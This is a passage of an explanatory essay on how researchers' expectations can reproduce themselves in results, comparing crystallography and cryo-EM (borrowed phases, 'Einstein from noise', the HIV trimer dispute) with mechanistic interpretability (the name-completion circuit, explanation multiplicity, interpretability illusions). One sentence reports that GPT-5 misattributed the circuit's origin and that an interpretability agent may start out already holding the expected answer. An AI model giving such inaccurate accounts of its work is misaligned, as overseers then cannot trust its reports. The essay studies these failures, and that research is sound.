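# Guarding interpretability against finding the mechanism researchers expect

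## What the two fields infer and from what evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research concerned with what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Structural biologists study the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers in both fields reconstruct something they cannot see from measurements that mean little until they are processed, and the processing often starts from a guess about the answer. If the guess has enough influence, the result reproduces it and looks like a discovery. Structural biologists have dealt with this problem for longer than interpretability researchers. They have argued about how to catch wrong structures, including this kind, since at least 1990, when a series of serious published errors led crystallographers to devote a whole meeting to accuracy and reliability, as Kleywegt recounts in *On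 vital aid* (2009).

### Protein structures from X-rays and electrons

In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal in which a huge number of copies of a protein line up in a regular array, and they send X-rays through it. The electrons in the protein scatter the X-rays, and a detector records a pattern of spots. Behind each spot is a wave, which has an amplitude (its height) and a phase (where its crests fall relative to those of the other waves). The brightness of the spot gives the amplitude. Nothing on the detector gives the phase. Crystallographers need both, because the electron density at a point (x, y, z), and with it the position of the atoms, is a sum over all the waves:

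ρ(x, y, z) = (1/V) Σ |F| cos[2π(hx + ky + lz) − α]

Here h, k and l label the spot, |F| is the amplitude, α is the missing phase and V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit.

The missing phases carry more information than the measured amplitudes, so whoever supplies them determines most of the image. Taylor (2010), in *Introduction to phasing*, reproduces a well-known demonstration in which combining the amplitudes from a duck's diffraction pattern with the phases from a cat's produces a picture of a cat.

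Crystallographers can get phases by experiment, for instance by soaking the crystal in a solution of heavy atoms and measuring how the spots change. According to *Protein X-ray Crystallography and Drug Discovery*, this gives phases free of bias but takes extra and sometimes tedious work. The usual shortcut is molecular replacement, which starts with the known structure of a related protein (Taylor's rule of thumb is that more than a quarter of the sequence should match). The crystallographer finds how that structure would sit in the new crystal, calculates phases from it, and combines them with the measured amplitudes to make a density map. The crystallographer then builds an atomic model into the map, refines it by adjusting the atoms until the calculated amplitudes agree better with the measured ones, calculates new phases, and repeats the process. *Averaged kick maps* (Pražnikar, Afonine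 and colleagues, 2009) points out that the model is then the only source of phases, so the map that is supposed to correct the model comes partly from the model.

Single-particle cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) needs no crystal. Cheng, Grigorieff and colleagues (2015) describe the steps in *A Primer to Single-Particle Cryo-Electron Microscopy*. Researchers freeze a thin layer of protein solution and photograph it with electrons, at a low dose because electrons destroy the sample. The resulting images have very little contrast and show particles at unknown angles. Researchers first find the particles, then group and average similar views, and then build a rough three-dimensional map. To refine the map, a program calculates how it would look from many directions and finds the best match for each particle image, which gives three angles and two shifts for that image. The program then rebuilds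 the map from thousands of images placed this way and repeats the cycle, so each map determines how the images are oriented when building the next one.

### A circuit that completes a sentence with a name

Much of the interpretability literature uses an example from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences that break off just before a name. In one, Mary and John go to a shop together, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". Across such sentences, it scores the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. The task has stayed popular partly because it is convenient. The right answer is a single token, so success is easy to score, and researchers can vary names, places and sentence patterns in a controlled way, as *Reading Task Failure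 Off the Activations* (2026) notes.

As the model processes the sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every word at every layer. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. An attention head copies information from some word positions to others, and it "attends" to a word when it gives that word a large weight in the copying. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model's answer comes mainly from 26 of these heads, in seven classes. Some heads detect that John has occurred twice. Others, the "S-inhibition" heads, make later heads attend less to the repeated name. "Name mover" heads then copy the remaining name. Researchers call a subset of components and connections a circuit when they propose that it carries out one behaviour.

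The evidence came mostly from interventions. In an ablation, the researcher disables a component and observes the effect on the output. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's activation with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation with the one the same component produced on a different input. Wang and colleagues used a finer version that changes a head's influence only along chosen routes. They measured the results by the gap between the model's scores for the two names, which was 3.56 on average.

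Wang and colleagues then ran the circuit alone, with every other head ablated, and the gap came within 0.46 of the full model's, a faithfulness of 87%. Faithfulness was a lenient test, because a simpler circuit that left out two of the seven classes of heads did about as well. So they also required completeness: the circuit and the model should still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Removing heads at random revealed no problem, but a search for the most damaging removals found sets of heads that left the two as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original gap.

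Other methods work with smaller or more abstract units than heads. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines features as geometric structures in the activations, often directions, that both predict a concept and affect how the model expresses it. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a chosen property, such as whether a name is a repeat. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. After training, researchers examine the features and try to work out what each one represents.

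### Four problems that pass for one

At least four separate problems here could be called "bias", and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Model bias occurs when an assumed structure or hypothesis makes the result resemble it more than the data warrant. The bias arises in the calculation, so phases borrowed from a related protein push the map towards that protein even if the crystallographer has no opinion. In Kleywegt's distinction between random and systematic errors, model bias is a systematic error, which repeated measurement does not shrink as it would a random one.

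Confirmation bias comes from the analyst, who collects, selects or reads evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. It can occur even when the software has no flaws. The analyst can also be an AI agent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints GPT-5's description of the name-completion circuit, which includes the name movers and S-inhibition heads but credits the original research to the wrong company. An agent asked to rediscover that circuit may well have the expected answer before it starts.

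Overfitting is a separate problem, in which a procedure with enough freedom fits the noise in the data as well as the signal. Cheng and colleagues describe features that emerge in cryo-EM maps because the program has aligned noise, with no outside standard for separating it from the signal in an image. These features can appear even if no one expects them. When the program aligns the noise to a reference structure, overfitting and model bias occur together, which is one reason people confuse them.

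The fourth problem, non-identifiability, occurs when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. It can arise even with perfect data and no expectations. Crystallography has a mild form of it. Measurements from a single heavy-atom derivative leave two possible phases for each spot, and a second derivative usually resolves the ambiguity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a more severe form in a neural network with two hidden layers of three neurons. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its sub-networks and found 85 that reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Each of these can be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places and ways in which the network could be implementing one or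 the other, all with perfect scores. They count two explanations as incompatible when both address the same behaviour with the same strategy but differ in the algorithm or its location.

Held-out data, the standard remedy for overfitting, would do little about this, because XOR has only four possible inputs and all 85 circuits already handle them correctly. Similarly, hiding the expected answer from the analyst counters confirmation bias but does not change borrowed phases.

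### Where expectation enters

Researchers' expectations first influence the results when they select their data. Cheng and colleagues warn that people who pick particles by hand tend to favour familiar and clearly visible views and may leave out rarer orientations that the reconstruction needs. Programs that pick particles by comparing them with a template risk reproducing the template. In the name-completion study, the selection happened earlier, when Wang and colleagues chose a task in part because a simple algorithm solves it. They generated their sentences from 15 templates. When they later added a sentence that repeated Mary's name as well, the model assigned a higher probability to the wrong name 23% of the time, and some of the heads attended to words in a way the original analysis did not cover.

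Researchers' expectations can also enter through the computation. Borrowed phases are the clearest case in crystallography. In interpretability, much depends on the direction of the search. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish between breaking a network into parts and then working out what each part does, and starting with a concept and looking for parts that match. Probes take the second approach, since someone must name the property before training the probe. Sparse autoencoders take the first, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses one has already accepted that features are sparse and combine linearly, even though the method can look free of theory.

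The last decision is when to stop building the model. Two trained crystallographers who took part in *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* found that the hardest part of the job was deciding whether to keep building where the density was poor. Because there is no agreed rule, *The N14 anti-afamin antibody Fab* describes two deposited models of the same structure, a conservative one and one called "enthusiastic". Enthusiastic building can lead to errors. *Twilight reloaded* (Weichenberger, Pozharski and Rupp, 2017) reports misread density in a significant number of structures that show a protein with a short peptide bound to it.

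Interpretability researchers can't stop when they run out of density, so their stopping point is, if anything, more arbitrary. Wang and colleagues had a simple three-step explanation once they had found the name movers. They then knocked out all the name movers at once, and the gap between the names shrank by only 5% because other heads had taken over the job. They added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit. If they had stopped one experiment sooner, their published account would have been simpler but less accurate. Even so, they left out some checks on the heads that detect repetition, for lack of time.

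### Where the comparison is weak

A crystallographer works with weak, noisy measurements averaged over a vast number of molecules and the time of the exposure. In contrast, interpretability researchers can make exact observations, repeat experiments perfectly, and intervene on any part of the network at any moment, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress. Any remaining uncertainty must come mostly from the choice of inputs, metrics and hypotheses.

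Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how large that uncertainty can be for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. He crossed seven kinds of analytic choice, including the search method, the type of ablation, the metric and the random sample of sentences, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how widely it is spread. Two randomly drawn combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

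The random sample of sentences hardly mattered. With the sample held constant, the disagreement was still 73.1%, whereas agreeing on a single metric reduced it to 59.4%. Laboratory scientists would hope to reduce such disagreement by collecting more data, but here more sentences of the same sort would barely reduce it. The headline figure needs some discounting because it covers one model and one task, one of the four metrics supplied about half of the surviving circuits, and much of the disagreement concerns circuit size. When Mahale held size fixed and dropped it from the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

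Choices matter in structural biology too. Kleywegt says that no two crystallographers will ever produce identical final models from the same data, but the models tend to be similar. Cheng and colleagues compare two reconstructions of an ion channel, TRPV1, that different software produced from the same set of images. Only about 60% of the particles in the best group were the same, but the maps look very similar, with noticeable differences only in the weaker outer regions. The percentage of shared particles isn't directly comparable to the percentage of shared connections, but nothing in the TRPV1 case resembles a split between early and late layers.

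One reason may be that a protein has a physical structure that researchers can be right or wrong about. This is slightly simplified, because proteins move and a single set of atomic positions only summarizes their structure. Protein models usually miss the X-ray data by about four times the experimental error, according to *The Untangle Challenge for accurate ensemble models* (2026), which is part of an effort to replace single structures with ensembles. Still, researchers are studying a physical molecule and can check the results of one technique with another.

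Researchers disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation in the same sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does. They adapt a classic argument about science, that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were nowhere near true. Networks predict new data so well, they argue, that their internal representations must correspond to something real, and so must contain an explanation for researchers to find. If a researcher's account then correctly predicts the activations at every layer, including when researchers intervene on the network, it would be a strange coincidence for the account to be wrong. This is a decent reason to think such an account is roughly right, but a much weaker reason to think that only one account could pass these tests. Méloux and colleagues found rival algorithms with perfect scores in the same tiny network.

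The two sides do not quite apply the same test, since a match at every layer is a stricter demand than the criteria Méloux and colleagues examined. Méloux and colleagues also used toy networks, but widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Greater size alone would therefore not obviously reduce the number, although training a network on several tasks at once did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits perform the same function in Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. That would be the milder kind of multiplicity, in which different circuits carry out one computation. Mahale tested for it in GPT-2 small and found that his circuits were nearly unrelated in both function and structure.

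Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. It might be enough for it to predict the model's behaviour and let people control it, even if other explanations might do so equally well. Similarly, Barez and colleagues say that a direction that makes a model refuse more or fewer requests need not be the only way the model represents refusal. An explanation can still fail, whether or not there is a single correct one. For example, an account of the name-completion circuit fails if it wrongly predicts the effect of a new ablation.

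## How a reference structure reproduces itself in noisy data

A successful prediction is weak evidence if the analysis used that prediction to produce the result. In structural biology, this can happen when a crystallographer takes phases from a model, when a program aligns noisy images to a reference, or when a template is used to choose which images to keep. It can happen even to careful researchers, and collecting more data can make the false result look better.

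### Borrowed phases

Judging by the duck and cat example, a map made by molecular replacement should look like the model that supplied its phases, and we can estimate how much with a short calculation. If A and B are unrelated proteins, each with many atoms scattered more or less at random, we can make a map from A's amplitudes and B's phases. We then compare it with the true map of B using a correlation, where 1 means identical apart from brightness and 0 means unrelated. At any one level of detail, this correlation equals the square of the average amplitude divided by the average of the squared amplitudes, which is π/4, or about 0.79, for randomly placed atoms. The map's correlation with the true map of A is about zero, even though A's crystal supplied every measurement.

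A mistake that large would soon come to light, because the model's amplitudes would disagree badly with the measured ones. Small mistakes are harder to notice. Treat the wave behind each spot as a complex number F, whose length is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. Suppose the model contributes F₀, with phase α₀, and some atoms missing from the model contribute a small extra amount Δ, with phase δ. The detector gives the length of F₀ + Δ, and the crystallographer attaches the model's phase to it. What goes into the map is then approximately

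|F| e^(iα₀) ≈ F₀ + ½Δ + ½Δ′

where Δ′ has the same amplitude as Δ but the phase 2α₀ − δ. That phase corresponds to no real arrangement of atoms, so Δ′ spreads across the map as noise. The atoms in the model appear at full strength and the missing ones at half strength.

The same calculation applies to atoms that are in the model but not in the protein. The map shows them at half strength, although it should be empty at their positions. A crystallographer who places a drug molecule in an empty pocket may therefore see density for it.

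Crystallographers usually plot a corrected map, which uses twice the measured amplitude minus the calculated one. In the same approximation, this restores missing atoms to full strength and cancels the false ones. The correction works less well when the model has large errors. Refinement also weakens it, because the program shifts correctly placed atoms to compensate for the false ones, which spreads the error into the phases of the whole model. A crystallographer who doubts a feature can therefore calculate an omit map, which leaves the feature out of the model, and check whether it still appears.

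### Einstein from noise

A cryo-EM image contains both amplitudes and phases, so researchers don't have to borrow either from another structure, but the program still has to align each image by matching it to a reference. The average of the aligned images can then resemble the reference even if the images contain only noise. Sigworth described this danger in 1998, and it is usually called "Einstein from noise" after a 2009 demonstration by Shatsky and colleagues, which *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reprints. They aligned 1,000 images of pure white noise to a photograph of Albert Einstein, and the average of those images showed his face.

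Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026), in *Einstein from Noise*, analyse a simplified version in which the program can only shift the images. Let x be the template, let nᵢ be one of M noise images, and let T(ℓ) move an image by ℓ pixels, wrapping around at the edge. The program first finds the best shift for each image and then averages the shifted images:

Rᵢ = the ℓ that maximizes ⟨nᵢ, T(ℓ)x⟩

x̂ = (1/M) Σ T(−Rᵢ) nᵢ

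The angle brackets mean that the program multiplies two images pixel by pixel and adds up the products, which gives a score for how well they match.

Any noise image resembles the template slightly in some position. The program finds that position and shifts the image so that the resemblance always lands in the same place. In the average, the resemblances add up while the rest of the noise mostly cancels. If the shifts didn't depend on the noise, the average would fade to zero as M grew.

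For example, suppose a template has 100 possible shifts and its shifted copies are mutually orthogonal, meaning that any two have a match score of zero. The 100 scores for an image of white noise are then independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and the largest averages about 2.5 standard deviations. After alignment, each noise image therefore has a component of about 2.5 standard deviations along the template, on average, while its other 99 components average very close to zero.

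One aligned image has a correlation of only about 0.25 with the template, because the total length of its noise is about 10 on the same scale. Averaging 10 aligned images raises the correlation to about 0.63, averaging 100 to 0.93, and averaging 1,000 to 0.99. Without alignment, the correlation would stay around zero, usually within about 0.1, however many images were averaged.

More data therefore makes the false result cleaner. The background grain fades as it would with a real signal, and repeating the experiment with fresh noise would produce nearly the same picture. Neither observation would give a researcher reason to suspect that the images contained only noise.

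Balanov and colleagues prove a version of this for white Gaussian noise without requiring the shifted copies to be orthogonal. An image, like a density map, is a sum of waves, and they show that the phase of each wave in the average converges to the phase of the same wave in the template. The mean squared error in the phase falls as 1/M, where M is the number of images. The magnitudes of the waves also converge to positive values, but these need not be proportional to the template's. The average can therefore have the wrong contrast, but its edges and outlines are in the right places because they depend mainly on the phases, which is also why a map with borrowed phases resembles its model.

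If the template is also very large and its shifted copies overlap little, the magnitudes are correct too, apart from an overall factor of σ√(2 log d), where σ is the noise level and d is the number of pixels. With d = 100 and σ = 1, this factor is about 3.0, compared with 2.5 in the worked example, so the formula is only a rough guide for small templates. In the same limit, the squared phase error of a wave is about 1/(4M|X|² log d), where |X| is its magnitude in the template. The phases of strong waves therefore become accurate first, and in a photograph these waves usually make up the broad shapes.

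Microscope noise is not exactly white or Gaussian, but Balanov and colleagues prove that the average still correlates positively with the template for a very broad class of noise, even when the phases do not converge. In simulations with signals only eight pixels long, uniform and Poisson noise left a phase error that more data did not remove. With 1,024 pixels, the error again fell as 1/M.

These proofs cover shifts, but real particles also rotate in three dimensions. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, study sets of points that can rotate or reflect, including cases where only a flattened view is observed. When the data are pure noise, the expected average has the same principal directions as the template, although it may be stretched or squashed along them. Adding more observations reduces the random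 variation in this average but does not remove the template from it.

A little real signal may not help much either. Yin and Ling show that, if the template has enough independent directions, a weak signal of strength η changes the expected average only in proportion to η². The false picture can therefore remain almost unchanged even when every image contains the signal. Their model is much simpler than a real reconstruction because it assumes that the program already knows which point in an observation corresponds to which point in the template.

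*Einstein from Noise* suggests using smooth templates with the fine detail filtered out. Templates reproduce themselves most faithfully when their power is spread evenly across coarse and fine detail, so smoothing should weaken the effect. But smoothing doesn't remove the coarse shape, which may be what the researchers are arguing about.

### Images chosen because they match

A program has to find particles before it can align them. Training notes from NCCAT (2020), a US centre for cryo-EM, describe the standard approach, in which the program compares one or more reference images with every position in a micrograph and scores each match. It then keeps the patches that score above a threshold.

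In pure noise, a few patches will pass by luck. With white noise of unit variance and a template scaled to unit length, about one patch in 14,000 scores above 3.8. These patches score about 4.0 on average, but they still average zero in every direction perpendicular to the template. Their mean is therefore about four times the template, plus some noise that shrinks as the program collects more patches. This resemblance appears even without alignment, because the program has discarded nearly all the patches that would have cancelled it.

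Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026) prove in *Structure from Noise* that when a researcher selects patches using many templates and then sorts them into classes, the class centres become scaled copies of the templates, given enough data and a high enough threshold. If neighbouring pixels in the noise are correlated, the centres become distorted copies instead. For M selected patches of d pixels and a threshold T, the squared error is at most C₁d/M + C₂/T², where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Small patches are therefore more vulnerable than large ones when the same number are selected.

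A higher threshold rejects more noise when real particles are present, but the noise that still gets through resembles the template more closely. Balanov and colleagues propose choosing thresholds to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of picks that are noise. This seems more useful than raising the threshold, since a stack of images that is mostly noise will be misleading at any threshold.

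They also tested ordinary cryo-EM software. They generated 1,000 micrographs of pure noise and picked 200,000 "particles", in one run with views of a malaria parasite's ribosome as templates and in another with views of the enzyme beta-galactosidase. They then gave the picks to RELION, a widely used reconstruction program, without supplying the expected structure. The class averages looked like ribosomes in the first case and like beta-galactosidase in the second.

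In a three-dimensional version, they searched a tomogram, a volume that researchers normally reconstruct from a series of tilted images but which here contained only noise. They used 50 rotated copies of beta-galactosidase as templates to select 20,000 small volumes, then built a structure from those volumes. The structure had a correlation of 0.9 with the template. So a reconstruction that starts without a reference can still depend on one, because the reference was used to select the data.

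Neural-network pickers have no explicit template, but they learn what a particle looks like from training examples. Balanov and colleagues ran the developers' pretrained version of Topaz, a common picker of this kind, on pure-noise micrographs. They lowered its acceptance threshold from an estimated 50% chance of a particle to 25%, which users sometimes do with faint images but which makes false picks more likely. The average of Topaz's picks had a faint circle in the middle, while the average of randomly chosen patches was essentially blank. Maps from two independent halves of the picks also agreed with each other, so that common check did not expose the problem.

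Pure noise is an extreme test, so they also made micrographs that contained beta-galactosidase, with a noise variance about 25 times that of the signal. They picked particles using either the correct structure or the ribosome as the reference, and separately retrained Topaz on examples of each.

| Picker | Structure used as template or for training | Correlation of the map with beta-galactosidase | Resolution in pixels (lower is better) |
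|---|---|---:|---:|
| Template matching | Beta-galactosidase | 0.69 | 2.99 |
| Template matching | Ribosome | 0.59 | 4.65 |
| Retrained Topaz | Beta-galactosidase | 0.24 | 6.84 |
| Retrained Topaz | Ribosome | 0.08 | 17.08 |

With the ribosome as the template, the map became a hybrid of the two structures. Its correlation with the true structure fell by only 0.10, and a researcher with real data could not measure that drop because the true structure would be unknown. The retrained Topaz did much worse, but it gave a poor map even when its training examples were correct, so the table does not fairly compare the two kinds of picker in general.

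A ribosome looks nothing like beta-galactosidase, so the contamination is easy to see. Balanov and colleagues point out that a nearly correct template could be more dangerous, because its errors would look plausible, and researchers usually choose a template because they think it is nearly correct. In one check, called baited reconstruction, researchers remove part of the template before picking particles, then look for that part in the result.

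### The dispute over the HIV trimer

The best-known argument about this problem concerns the envelope trimer, the spike that HIV uses to enter cells. It consists of three copies each of two proteins, gp120 and gp41. The trimer is the only target for antibodies that neutralize the virus, so vaccine designers badly wanted to know its structure.

*Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (Mao et al., 2012) presents a cryo-EM map of the trimer's precursor, before an enzyme cuts each of its three chains into gp120 and gp41. The map has a resolution of about 11 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a smaller number means finer detail). It shows a cage-like structure with an empty space around the central axis. In 2013, Mao and colleagues published a map of the uncut trimer in the journal PNAS at about 6 Å, which should be enough to make out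 helices.

Three critics replied in the same journal that year. Yin and Ling recount that Richard Henderson explained how picking with a template can produce a convincing three-dimensional map from noise, and that Marin van Heel, in *Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise*, demonstrated the effect on micrographs of random noise. The third reply was Subramaniam's *Structure of trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins* (2013). According to *Einstein from Noise*, the main question was whether the images contained any useful biological data.

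Henderson and van Heel argued that the method could find a trimer in noise. This doesn't show that Mao and colleagues' micrographs contained only noise, but it means that the map's resemblance to a trimer could no longer count as evidence that trimers were there. Mao and colleagues needed evidence that did not depend on the template. *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013), which Henderson co-authored, offers a control that replaces the fine detail in the images with noise.

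Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski (2013), in *Reply to Subramaniam, van Heel, and Henderson*, defended the structures partly by pointing to the step after picking. They used maximum-likelihood alignment, which weights many possible placements of each image by probability instead of committing to the best match. They argued that if the picks were only noise, this step would not simply return the template used to pick them.

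This argument has some merit. *Robustness of signal detection in cryo-electron microscopy via a bi-objective-function approach* later tried a similar control, using a view of the HIV trimer as a template to pick from pure noise and then aligning the picks by maximum likelihood. The alignment started from a noise image, a featureless blurred circle or the average of the picks, and the blurred circle helped suppress the template's influence.

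However, the experiments in *Structure from Noise* suggest that weighing alternative placements is not a generally reliable safeguard. RELION does this too, and it recovered the templates from selected noise even though it started without a reference. Balanov and colleagues also gave unselected noise to a probabilistic classification program that started from views of beta-galactosidase. After 20 rounds, the averages still resembled those views, although less closely than after template picking. Probabilistic alignment can weaken the bias, but it can't establish that the images contain a molecule.

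Three papers with new structures came out that October. Bartesaghi, Merk and colleagues, whose abstract appears on Proteopedia, an online encyclopedia of molecules, used cryo-EM to study the trimer bound to an antibody. Their map, at about 6 Å, had three gp41 helices at the core, where Mao and colleagues had reported a cavity. Subramaniam was the last author, so one of the critics also had a competing structure. Researchers at the Scripps Research Institute and Weill Cornell Medical College together published two more structures in *Science*. Grant, in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work*, reported that the findings of all three papers agreed with one another and contradicted the cavity, and that some scientists wanted the PNAS paper retracted.

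The new structures made the cavity much less believable, but they did not prove that the disputed map came from noise, because the samples differed. Mao and colleagues had studied an uncut trimer from the membrane with nothing bound to it, whereas the *Science* papers described a soluble, cut version, and Bartesaghi and colleagues studied a trimer with an antibody attached. Such differences can change a protein's shape. The controversy also had a lasting effect on how people teach the method. For example, NCCAT (2022) uses the HIV trimer in its training slides to warn against template picking in very noisy images.

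The agreement among the new structures was also better evidence than another cryo-EM map would have been. NRAMM's *HIV Envelope Trimer* notes that the *Science* structures came independently from cryo-EM and X-ray crystallography. A crystal structure can inherit errors from borrowed phases, but it involves no particle picking, so a bad picking template could not explain why the two methods agreed.

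## How an expected mechanism reproduces itself in a neural network analysis

A cryo-EM template can reproduce itself because it affects which images the program keeps and where it places them. Interpretability researchers make similar choices about which inputs to look at, what to search for and how to score the result, and any of these choices can lead them back to the hypothesis they started with. Most of the documented cases come from researchers who set out to break a method, so these cases are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

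### Reading a concept off the strongest examples

One way to find out what a neuron does is to run many inputs through the network, collect those that activate it most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on BERT, an early Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT's final layer summarizes a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections of text.

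The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of particular songs. The top sentences in one set of Wikipedia passages reported events and began with a date, while those in a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one collection would have found a clear concept that was wrong for the others.

Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random draws. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets, so the top examples did have something in common. However, they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers. The samples were small (25 sets for neurons, 33 for random directions and 29 random sets), but there is no sign that patterns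 were more common for neurons than for random directions. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Most of this comes from how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so if one sentence scores highly in some direction, its neighbours usually do too. The ten highest-scoring sentences will then share a subject whether or not the direction represents it. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the highest-scoring cluster differs from one collection to the next.

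Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether words became steadily more common or steadily less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any one collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still more than the 0.5% or so we would expect if the collections were unrelated, which is the product of the four separate rates. A researcher who looks at only one collection can't tell which directions are consistent.

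Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets, and some later researchers did. For example, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next word, using prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text datasets. The prompts that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of these datasets. This makes a false pattern less likely, although a neuron that responds strongly to only one kind of text could still mislead researchers.

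### A direction that works only when someone patches it

Interventions should be harder to fool than lists of examples, because they test whether something affects the output. Suppose a component has activations a_A on input A and a_B on input B. To patch a single direction v, with length 1, a researcher replaces only the part of a_B that lies along v:

a_B′ = a_B + [(a_A − a_B) · v] v

Researchers rarely know the direction v in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for it automatically. The researcher names a variable, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence, and the program adjusts v until patching along it changes the output as if that variable had changed. The researcher's hypothesis is therefore part of the program's optimization objective.

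Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this search can succeed with a direction the network does not normally use. The search can combine two directions that would not work separately. One, called disconnected, varies with the input but does not affect later parts of the network. The other, called dormant, could change the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. When a researcher patches along a mixture of the two, the difference in the disconnected part determines how far to move the activation, and this movement also changes the dormant part.

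"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" gives an example in which a patch works perfectly without changing the value that carries the signal. A network copies its input x using three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The third value does the copying, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second is normally 0. If we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, along an equal mixture of the first two directions, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

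They found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task when they looked for the order of the names in the layer 8 MLP. An MLP is a block that processes each word position separately, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this one. It has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected. They measured a patch's effect as the percentage by which it reduces the gap between the scores for the two names, so an effect above 100% means the model now tends to prefer the wrong name.

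| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole set of activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Removing the disconnected part of the direction there, which the name mover heads do not read, left most of the direction's effect intact, but removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly favored the right answer.

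Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence patterns, but this held-out data did not reveal the problem. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction seems to depend more on where the MLP is in the network than on what it computes, so they expect most MLPs between two communicating components to contain such a direction.

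Several developers of DAS disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They said that these directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that a good feature may have a disconnected part because nothing keeps activations out of directions that later layers ignore. In the copying network, the third hidden value splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the connected part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues call genuine.

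This counterexample depends on leaving the connected part at its original length, which is less than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but patching with the rescaled direction gives an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. The misleading mixture passes too, because the network has only one output, and so every direction that affects it has the same connected part after rescaling. The example therefore can't show whether the test is good or bad, and the evidence from GPT-2 has to be judged without it.

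Makelov and colleagues concede that calling something an "illusion" presupposes some idea of the true explanation. The MLP might contain two real signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, and patching one direction might separate them. They think this is unlikely because such a direction appears even with random weights, and because nearly every MLP along the route would need signals that cancel. This is a good argument that most of these directions don't separate real signals, but it doesn't rule out that a particular one does.

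Their second experiment, on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, is more open to criticism. Using DAS, they found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for instance, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only mean "return this answer", and that a proper test would use facts not used to train it.

### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

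DAS searches only for linear directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without that restriction. They used causal abstraction, in which a researcher writes an algorithm with intermediate variables and looks for those variables in the network. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if swapping a variable's value in the algorithm always gives the same answer as swapping the matching part of the network.

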